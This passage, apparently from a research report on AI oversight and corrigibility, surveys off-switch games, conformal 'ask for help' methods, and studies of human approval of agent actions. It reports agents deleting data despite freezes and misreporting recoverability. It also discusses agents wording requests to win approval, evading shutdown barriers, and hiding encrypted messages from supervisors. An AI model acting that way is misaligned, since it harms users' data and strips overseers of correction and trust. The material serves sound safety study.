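The larger difficulty is that the method needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has. Their theorems therefore show what an agent could achieve if it could already recognise unfamiliar cases, but how to give it that ability is a large part of what the designer wanted to know. For example, if the agent's description of a table leaves out court orders, a table protected by one can look identical to a hundred worthless tables, and the agent will treat it as familiar.

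### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with missing hypotheses by making the list enormous. Their agent considers a set of world-models that can include every world a computer could simulate, and gives each a probability that it updates with experience. It then takes the most probable ones until their total passes a threshold β, and chooses the plan whose result is best in the worst of those worlds:

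choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over these worlds ν, of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the reward that the policy can expect in that world, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose the database agent assigns 60% probability to a world in which an old table is scratch work, 25% to one in which a monthly report uses it, 12% to one in which it holds the only copy of last year's invoices, and 3% to one in which a court has ordered the company to keep it. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first three worlds, which add up to 97%. Deleting the table would be ruinous in the third, so the agent leaves it alone. With β = 0.98, it would also consider the world with the court order.

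An agent like this rarely tries anything new, so it needs an operator to show it what works. At each step, it randomly draws one possible world and one guess about the operator's behavior from its beliefs, then uses them to estimate how well the operator would do. It asks the operator for help when that estimate beats its own worst case by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever every plan it has could turn out to be worth nothing.

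Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run, with probability 1, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the operator's, and that the probability of asking the operator falls to zero. They give no rate for either, so we can't tell from the theorem how long the agent would keep asking, which could be a week or a thousand years.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any event E that is not too complicated for the agent's world-models to represent. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

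1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigns to a world identical to the real one, except that all rewards stop forever once E happens. Until E happens, the agent cannot distinguish this world from the real one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it in the set, and in that world any plan that causes E earns nothing afterward. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it.

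The guarantee requires extreme caution. If w is one in a million, the agent needs a β of 0.99999999 to be 99% sure of avoiding E. At that level it takes a vast number of far-fetched dangers seriously, and presumably asks about many of them. The guarantee also covers only events that have never happened before. If the operator deletes the last copy of a record even once while the agent is learning, the guarantee no longer covers that kind of loss.

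The theorem assumes little about the operator's quality, only that the agent's list of possible operators includes the real one. The agent can also outperform the operator. In one example, the operator tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But a very pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the operator would never take, so it improves on the operator mostly by choosing better among the actions the operator would take.

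Nobody could run this agent in a complicated world, because a list of possible worlds broad enough to include the real one is far too long to search. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal that practical methods might approximate.

### Learning what is safe from what the operator might do

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, returns to a short list of hypotheses and gets much better numerical results. The agent has N hypotheses about a world with finitely many states and actions, each describing both how the world works and how the operator behaves. Some states are traps, which permanently reduce what anyone can achieve. At each step the agent either acts or delegates, letting the operator act while it watches.

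Kosoy assumes that the operator never does anything that leads into a trap, and in every state has at least some small probability of taking the best action. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the operator might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the first assumption implies that the action is safe, provided that the true hypothesis is among them. If the action fails this check, the agent delegates to the operator.

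The results depend on a discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that says how much the agent cares about the future. It looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. As that horizon lengthens,

- regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4)
- the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4)

A horizon 10,000 times as long therefore requires only about ten times as many requests. But the bound also grows slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so a list of 10,000 hypotheses multiplies it by more than a million.

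Regret here measures the distance from the best possible policy, not from the operator's. The agent can therefore far outperform an operator who chooses well only one time in twenty, provided the operator's other choices are merely inefficient. But the assumption about traps is very demanding. If a tired operator makes a fatal deletion one time in a thousand, the agent may learn that its operator sometimes makes such deletions and conclude that they are safe.

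The four results ask for different things from the operator and offer different things in return:

| Result | How requests grow | What the operator must be like | Can the agent outperform the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | As T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Follows a fixed policy that the agent can learn | No promise beyond avoiding catastrophe nearly as well |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | As T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | The same | No promise beyond earning nearly as much |
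| Cohen and Hutter | The chance of a request falls to zero at an unknown rate | Is on the agent's list of possible operators | Yes, in some environments |
| Kosoy | As (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | Yes, and it approaches the best possible policy |

For the company with the database agent, the choice depends mostly on which method's assumption it can defend. Kosoy's method might suit a narrow job with a few dozen well-understood kinds of table and a careful operator. Checking for similar past cases makes more sense when the work is varied, but the agent will then keep asking the operator questions for a long time.

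### Conformal prediction and robots that ask

A language model attaches a confidence to each of its answers, but it doesn't give the designer a list of hypotheses or a reliable measure of similarity. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can use these confidences even when they are badly wrong. The designer tests the model on cases with known answers and uses the results to set a threshold for when the model should ask the operator. The method's guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the test cases.

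*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to robots that follow spoken-style instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave". A language model proposes four possible next steps, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and gives each option a confidence score. The researchers collected 400 examples with known right answers and recorded the model's confidence in the right option for each. For a success rate of 85%, the cutoff was the confidence level that the right option had reached in slightly more than 85% of the examples.

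Suppose that level is 0.2 and there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both pass, and the robot asks which one the person means. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl passes, and the robot puts it in the microwave.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task and not just each step. A robot that chooses correctly 95% of the time at each of ten independent steps gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

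They ran the method on real robots and compared it with a robot that never asked:

| Task | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without asking | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | In 58% of steps and 92% of trials |
| Moving and disposing of objects in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | In 67% of trials |

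Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the first task and raised it by half in the second, and the share of correct plans was close to the target both times. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, not whether the arm carries it out. The robot also asked often, but the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary household requests.

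A simpler method, which adds up the model's stated confidences until they pass a threshold, produced the same share of correct plans in the kitchen but asked for help in 81% of trials. The choice of language model also affected how often the system asked. In a test without the robot, GPT-3.5 was biased toward the last two options on the list, and the system met the target only by asking 86% of the time. The model's unreliable confidence estimates therefore took up more of the operator's time instead of causing more failures, which a designer would prefer.

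All this assumes, as Ren and colleagues did in their experiments, that the person always answers correctly. Wrong answers need a separate remedy.

### Why 95% coverage does not prevent disasters

A 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, and it doesn't determine which cases fail. The database agent takes 1,000 actions a day, so the guarantee allows it to leave the right option off its list 50 times. All ten of the day's dangerous actions could be among those 50. If several wrong options remain, the agent still asks and the operator can stop it, but if only one remains, the agent acts on it without asking.

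The company could calibrate the method on dangerous actions alone and aim much higher than 95%, but it would run short of data. With N examples, conformal prediction cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1 in N + 1 unless the agent keeps every option and asks every time. With the 400 examples that Ren and colleagues used, the lowest rate it could guarantee is 1 in 401. To keep its yearly chance of a disaster at 1% without other safeguards, the database agent needs an error rate of about 1 in 363,000, and so about 363,000 dangerous actions with known right answers. At ten a day, the company would need 99 years to collect them, and the mix of cases would have changed by then.

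Conformal prediction is better suited to the other 990 actions. If someone tells the agent to "rebuild the customer index" and there are two, a wrong guess wastes a few minutes, so a method that guesses wrong one time in twenty may be acceptable. For deletions, a rule that the agent must always ask is simpler and safer.

### Language-model agents with incomplete instructions

Most agents in use in 2026 have no such mechanism. Whether the language model detects that something is missing from an instruction depends on its training and its prompt. Ren and colleagues also tested this approach by prompting the model to list the options it considered plausible, which worked worst of all the methods they compared. Asking it only whether it was certain or uncertain did well at some success rates, but gave the designer no way to choose the rate.

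Models have improved a lot since then, but the seven that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested often went ahead without something they needed, and written instructions to pause made at least one of them ask far too often.

GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer unintended outcomes than older models in OpenAI's workplace test, but we can't tell from a count of bad outcomes whether a model asked or guessed correctly. The difference matters for companies with unusual habits. If a company keeps its only copy of the payroll in a table called "temp", a model that has become very good at guessing what most companies want will probably delete the table.

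The company could test for this by giving the agent pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. For example, one instruction specifies which of two tables to archive, and the other does not. An agent that notices what it does not know will act on the first and ask about the second. If it acts on both, it is guessing, even if it chooses the right table. In half of the pairs, the company should make the less likely table the right one, so that an agent with good general knowledge cannot pass by luck.

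## Giving the agent reason to ask and to accept a refusal

An agent that notices an unfamiliar case still has to stop and ask, and then leave the table alone if the operator says no. Ordering it to do so may not be enough, because almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid interruption, even if nobody built in a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the database agent's task is to free two terabytes of disk space and the operator refuses half of its deletions, the refusals obstruct the task, much as a broken connection would.

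### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent would nevertheless let its operator stop it. In their game, the agent is considering one action, which has some value U to the operator. U may be negative. The operator knows U, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the operator. The result is worth U.
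- It can announce the action and wait. The result is worth U if the operator allows the action and 0 if the operator switches the agent off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The agent's goal is to maximise value for the operator, so both score every outcome the same way. Suppose the operator never makes a mistake and allows the action only when its value, U, is positive. Waiting then yields U if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, while acting at once yields U either way. So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result, the main theorem, holds even if the agent is very confident that the action is good.

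The theorem holds only if the agent treats the operator's answer as evidence about U. A lightning strike could also switch the agent off, but it would give the agent no evidence about whether the action was good, so the agent would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

Real operators make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e. On average, the agent's two main options are worth

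- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is better as long as e is below 0.4, so even a rather careless operator is worth asking. But if the agent is 99% confident that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.01. The first agent therefore has reason to ask an operator who errs 5% of the time, but the second does not. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent has reason to wait only if the operator is wrong less often than the agent's own best guess, so it has less reason to ask as its judgment improves relative to the operator's.

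Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is a self-driving car that should not give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The danger is that an agent may treat a competent adult like the toddler.

They also analyse an operator whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. If the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

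σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how strongly the operator's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the operator overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of informed corrections, and the second is the loss from the same number of random interruptions. The incentive therefore grows with uncertainty and shrinks when the operator's answers have little to do with U.

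An agent also has more reason to ask when a mistake would do far more harm than a correct action would do good. Suppose a good deletion gains 1, a bad one loses 1,000, and the agent is 99.99% sure that the deletion is good. Waiting for the operator's decision is then worthwhile if the operator's error rate is below about 9%. With equal stakes, the error rate would have to be below 0.01%. An agent can therefore still have reason to ask about irreversible actions when it no longer has any reason to ask about chores. The calculation resembles the designer's cost rule, but it uses the agent's own estimates of the loss and of the operator's competence, and either could be wrong.

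A designer can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that hardly knows what its operator wants is safe to interrupt but not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of value grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) identifies a more basic limitation, which is that the theorem assumes the agent is already trying to serve the operator's interests, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

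### When the agent and the operator know different things

In the original game, the operator knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something that the other doesn't. In their example, an agent has code that will delete some files for its operator. The operator knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

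| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the operator does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average value rises to 1.75. So an agent should sometimes act without asking, even if it wants exactly what its operator wants and the operator is perfectly rational.

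Garber and colleagues prove that an agent never needs to ask if it knows everything its operator knows, and that it can always ask without losing anything if its operator knows everything it knows. Between these extremes, giving the operator more information, or the agent less, can make the agent ask less often, and so can a limited channel for messages. But if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the operator can safely make every decision. For example, a database agent knows what is in the logs, and its operator knows about the accountant who opens a table every April. A complete request lets the operator use both pieces of information, which gives the agent more reason to wait for the answer.

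### The price of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that receives a series of orders and may ignore any of them. The agent uses the orders to estimate what its operator values, then takes the action that is best under that estimate. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the agent follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as how much more value the agent produces than one that always obeys.

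An agent that always obeys can never do better than its operator's orders. If the agent's model of its operator is correct and the operator sometimes makes mistakes, the best policy is to disobey some of the time. The agent mostly obeys at first, when it has little evidence. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only orders to do what it would have chosen anyway. In simulations with ten possible actions, less rational operators eventually gained more from a disobedient agent, but the agent took longer to learn from them.

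All this changes if the agent's model omits something the operator cares about. Such an agent obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. In the example of the table under a court order, the agent's model omits the order, so the agent can explain the operator's refusal only as a mistake. It then learns to discount the refusal it most needed to accept.

Irrelevant features in the model do much less harm than missing ones, and they make the agent more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features instead of too few. They also propose a test for missing features, based on the fact that a certain type of learning agent should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. The agent obeys unconditionally for a trial period, such as ten orders, and uses its model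 to check whether it would have followed each order if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, it keeps obeying after the trial.

They advise aiming eventually for agents that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience until then. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue for some disobedience now. For instance, a robot guide dog should ignore the command to go if a driver is running the red light. They want machines to explain their refusals and people to be able to override most refusals, but not those that protect bystanders.

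These positions are easier to reconcile for the database agent, because orders to act and orders to stop carry different risks. The company loses a few minutes if the agent questions an order to delete a table, but it may lose the table if the agent ignores an order not to delete it. The agent can therefore have some freedom to object to deletions but none to carry out one that the operator has refused.

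### An agent that has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the agent can learn about U only from the operator's decision. In the example with 60% confidence, waiting for an operator who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5. Suppose the agent could instead disable its off switch, find out for certain whether the action was good, and then decide. That would be worth 6, minus any loss from investigating. If that loss were less than 0.5, the agent would do better by disabling the switch.

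Yudkowsky's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, generalises this point. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from its operator. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it is still running then. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and needs people only until it has found out the colour.

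Russell replied that the example assumes an agent certain of something false, which can happen only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero. He argued that an agent that starts with a broad range of possibilities will act cautiously and keep asking. He also thought a small error might be tolerable. If the agent's final goal delivered 99.9% of what people could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without it.

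Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected any learning rule people now know how to write to settle on a goal far from what people value. A perfect rule would produce a trustworthy sovereign, but it still would not let anyone switch it off.

The disagreement is mostly about whether an agent could end up with a mistaken model of its operator that no evidence would correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a simple programming error can be enough. In one of the paper's games, an error gives the agent's reward formula the wrong sign in 10% of cases. In half of those, the agent takes an action that it calculates to be highly valuable but that loses the operator 50. No outcome is worth more than 2, so this 5% chance of losing 50 makes the operator's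 expected payoff negative. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to do better by ignoring it.

Russell is probably right that a well-designed agent would go on asking for a long time. But operators need an off switch most when the design is faulty, and an agent's uncertainty doesn't protect against a fault in the model that produces it. An agent with a narrow job could also realistically finish learning what its operators want. After a few years of approvals, the database agent might predict nearly every answer. Under Christiano's proposal to act on predicted approval, it would then stop asking, which is reasonable only if its predictions are also right about unusual tables.

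Some designs make an agent defer without relying on its uncertainty about its goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference one of several goals in strict order of priority, so that success at the task cannot outweigh it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Christiano's alternative as training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, in the hope that deference becomes stable. This is closer to how companies train language models to ask, since the models have no explicit list of possible goals to be uncertain about. Testing is needed to find out how far the trained behaviour extends beyond the training cases.

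### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies how an agent and its operator could learn when a request is worthwhile. A fixed AI model proposes an action at every step. A separate control layer then decides whether to play (carry out the action) or ask, while the operator simultaneously decides whether to trust or oversee. The operator can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the operator oversees. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead, so the operator cannot override an agent that chooses to play. This is realistic for actions too fast for an operator to interrupt, such as a deletion that takes nine seconds.

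The main theorem says that if the agent benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch cannot make the operator worse off. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that the value to each side splits into a shared part and a remainder:

- value to the agent = Φ + a term that depends only on the operator's behaviour
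- value to the operator = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour

When the agent switches to acting alone, the operator's behaviour stays the same, so any gain for the agent must come from a rise in Φ, which the operator shares. The operator's own remainder could still fall if the operator benefited separately from being asked. The second assumption, called ask-burden, rules out such a benefit. This assumption might be false for a company whose operators stay in practice by reviewing requests.

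The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the operator the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem then becomes almost trivial, because the two scores always rise together. Writing the list of unsafe actions is difficult. If it omits tables under court orders, the agent will learn to delete them without asking, and both scores will improve. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for scores that differ slightly, in which the possible harm to the operator grows with the difference.

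The researchers first tested the idea on a grid where they put lava across an efficient route that a model had already learned. The simulated operator could recognise lava but had no information about the goal, and it corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. The agent and operator learned to intervene in about 28% of steps, and the agent reached the goal without touching the lava.

The more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with email, payments, smart locks and other tools. In one, the user asks for a first trade without saying what to buy or how much. The researchers trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the agent and one as the operator, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. The agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The simulated operator oversaw 99.8% of risky situations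 and 2.7% of safe ones.

At those rates, the database agent would make about 49 requests a day, ten of them about dangerous actions. It would take about 22 dangerous actions a year without asking, and if one in fifty were a mistake, the company would lose a table that way roughly every two years. Real results would probably be worse, because in the experiment the researchers had labelled the risky situations in advance and scored the models accordingly, and review always led to a safe outcome. No person took part, so the experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate requests and reviews, but not that a tired operator would keep up with the agent.

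### Requests worded to win a yes

In the off-switch game, the operator's answer is useful because it depends on whether the action is good. An agent that chooses what the operator sees can weaken that dependence. It might describe a deletion as "routine cleanup of unused data" and leave out that the last backup expires tonight. The operator may then approve the deletion without knowing the risk, even though the agent formally asked and obeyed.

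This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose training rewards the database agent for each deletion it completes. Wording that gets more approvals then earns more reward, whether it is clearer or only more reassuring. In the earlier example, the operator refused 67 of 1,000 requests, and 18 of those refusals prevented a loss. If new wording raised the approval rate to 99%, only ten refusals would remain, so at least eight of those 18 harmful deletions would go through, even though the higher approval rate would look like an improvement.

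Garber and colleagues cite a result showing that when people can see only part of what a model does, training on their ratings can teach it to produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. They also cite a result showing that even an idealised agent that shares its operator's goals may have an incentive to interfere with what the operator observes.

A promise to obey refusals is therefore too weak. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the original definition of a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or turn it off, also ruled out deception. The paper's own narrower definition leaves out deception but still requires that the agent not try to prevent requests to shut down. An agent could break that rule without disabling any switch if it described an action misleadingly so that the operator saw no reason to object.

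An agent can also get approval by asking repeatedly. If the operator misses a harmful action 10% of the time, and each review is independent, an agent that submits the same deletion ten times has about a 65% chance of approval. The company should record each refusal and block the same command until the operator reopens the question. It should also avoid rewarding the agent for approvals, and have ordinary software supply the date of the last working backup as well as the row counts.

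### Two agents that did not wait

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025), drawing on his posts, reported that the agent deleted his live database after he had declared a freeze on changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Screenshots he posted, quoted in SFist (2025), show that the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model generated that text when asked for an explanation, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong.

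The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said there were backups. An operator who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

The second case involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. She had used the agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It started deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (her post is reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*). Most reports say she lost more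 than 200 emails, though the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

The cause seems to have been a routine step in agent software. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compacts a long history into a shorter one. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that this step dropped Yue's instruction while the agent was processing a large volume of data. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger the problem, so weeks of good behaviour there were weak evidence of how the agent would behave in the real one.

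The off-switch game does not describe either failure well. OpenClaw's agent no longer had Yue's instruction in its context, so better incentives would not have helped. Nothing suggests that it compared its judgment with hers and decided that it knew better. Replit's agent apparently still had its instructions and did not follow them, and better incentives might not have changed that.

### Enforcing the pause outside the model

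Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Replit also promised to block its agent from live systems, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. Blocking access is a better remedy than a more emphatic instruction, as it would have been at PocketOS.

Carey's games show the theoretical advantage of hard-coding the agent to shut down on command. The operator can then turn the losing game into one worth 0.9 on average, even though the reward formula is still wrong in 10% of cases. The designers need to get only one small component right, rather than the agent's entire model of what people value.

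The company could do this by denying the database agent permission to drop tables or change backups. A small separate program would hold that permission, show the operator the exact command, and run it only after approval. If the agent lost its instructions and tried to delete a table itself, the attempt would fail. The arrangement also gives the agent a reason to ask even when it has no doubts, since asking is the only way to get a deletion done.

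But the barrier also gives a faulty agent a reason to try to get around it. In another of Carey's games, the agent can avoid the situation in which the shutdown command works, and the losses return. Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not reliably fix this. If the reward is large, the agent shuts down even when it is working properly, but if it only makes up for what the agent loses by stopping, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the agent avoid it.

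The database agent might use its permission to correct entries to overwrite every row with blanks, or it might find an administrator's password in a log. The company can limit the damage by keeping backups that the agent's credentials can't access and by requiring approval for any command that changes more than a few hundred rows. The company can't anticipate every such case, so training the agent to ask is still worthwhile.

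The operator should also be able to stop the agent without relying on the model. A button on Yue's phone that revoked the agent's access to her email would have worked regardless of how the model responded to her messages.

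## Making sure the operator can judge what is asked

An approval step outside the model makes a deletion wait for the operator's answer, but this protects the data only if the operator can tell a bad deletion from a good one. Some operators approve a bad request because they don't look at it closely, while others look closely but lack the knowledge or skill to see the problem. Sending fewer requests may reduce inattention, but it doesn't help operators who lack that knowledge or skill.

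### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on attention. In August 2026 the company was about to let an automated reviewer approve most of its coding agent's actions, and it wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran either way.

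Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only six that it would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the automated reviewer alone.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The database agent's operator would reach the fiftieth request after 25 minutes if the agent asked about everything, but after five days if it asked only about its ten high-risk actions a day.

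The company could not keep its promise to its customers with a catch rate this low. If the operator stopped 13.6% of the agent's errors instead of the promised 90%, the yearly chance of losing data would rise from about 3.6% to about 27%.

The experiment probably understates how often a careful operator would refuse a dangerous command. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and they may have assumed the test environment was disposable, which would give them little reason to refuse. The drop after 50 requests may partly reflect who got that far, since people who click quickly see more requests. On the other hand, real mistakes often look more routine than the clearly dangerous commands in the test. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product, and it reports no false alarm rate for either the testers or the automated reviewer in this experiment.

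The company also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated reviewer. The users were working on their own projects, but they had chosen their own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work across the two groups. This result agrees in direction with the earlier one, but another company could not use either to determine its own operators' catch rate.

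In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the database agent's deletions.

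Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, which may be true, but the figure doesn't prove it because most actions are harmless. A perfect operator of the database agent would approve 98% of its requests. The rejections suggest that people read plans before answering, though they may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger.

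### Other studies of people supervising agents

People did better in a study that used fewer requests and plainer language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. However, 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 30 let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some probably welcomed the call, so not every approval was a lapse.

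In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 professional developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write. Careful code review can miss a deletion, because it may leave no trace in the finished code. The respondents were volunteers, and their answers were self-reported.

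People seem to pay more attention when an agent rarely asks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of OpenAI's web-browsing agent using websites with manipulative designs, such as harmful options turned on by default. They avoided ten of the 16 designs more often than when they worked alone, and two less often. They usually stepped in when the agent did something unexpected, and they almost always checked when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. Otherwise they tended to follow the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page. Each person supervised only eight tasks, so the study can't show whether people would stay this careful for months.

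### When the operator looks and still cannot tell

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people who used a coding agent for short programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the task's checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code four or five out of five.

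Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes). A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

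These programs were small, and the participants could in principle have found every defect. But an agent may also propose something its operator could not assess even with plenty of time. The capability gap is the distance between what the system can work out and what its operator can check. Suppose the database agent finds a way to halve storage costs by splitting tables across servers, but the new arrangement loses data only if two servers restart in a particular order. The operator might study the plan for 50 minutes and miss the flaw.

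Approval is weaker evidence that an action is safe when the operator is less able to judge it. Suppose one in fifty of the agent's high-risk actions is harmful. If the operator approves 95% of the harmless actions and 10% of the harmful ones, about one in 470 approved actions is harmful. An operator who cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones might approve 97% of both, leaving one in fifty approved actions harmful. The approval log would look much the same in both cases.

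An operator who is more intelligent than the system can have this problem too. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that generates pictures of cats and could hide encrypted messages in tiny variations of colour. In a picture with no message, those variations are random, and an encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the key. A supervisor without the key could not tell the two kinds of picture apart, however intelligent it was.

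### Asking the system to explain itself

Taylor and colleagues call this problem informed oversight. The aim is to train a system to act well and in ways its operator can accurately assess. They describe Christiano's suggestion that the system produce a report with each action. A program that writes novels, for example, would list the works it had drawn on or copied. The report should be as informative as possible even if it makes the action look worse, so training would have to reward both good actions and honest reports about bad ones.

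The database agent's report on a deletion could list the programs that read the table in the past year, when someone last restored its backup, and anything the agent failed to check. For the storage plan, it would need to describe the order of restarts that loses data.

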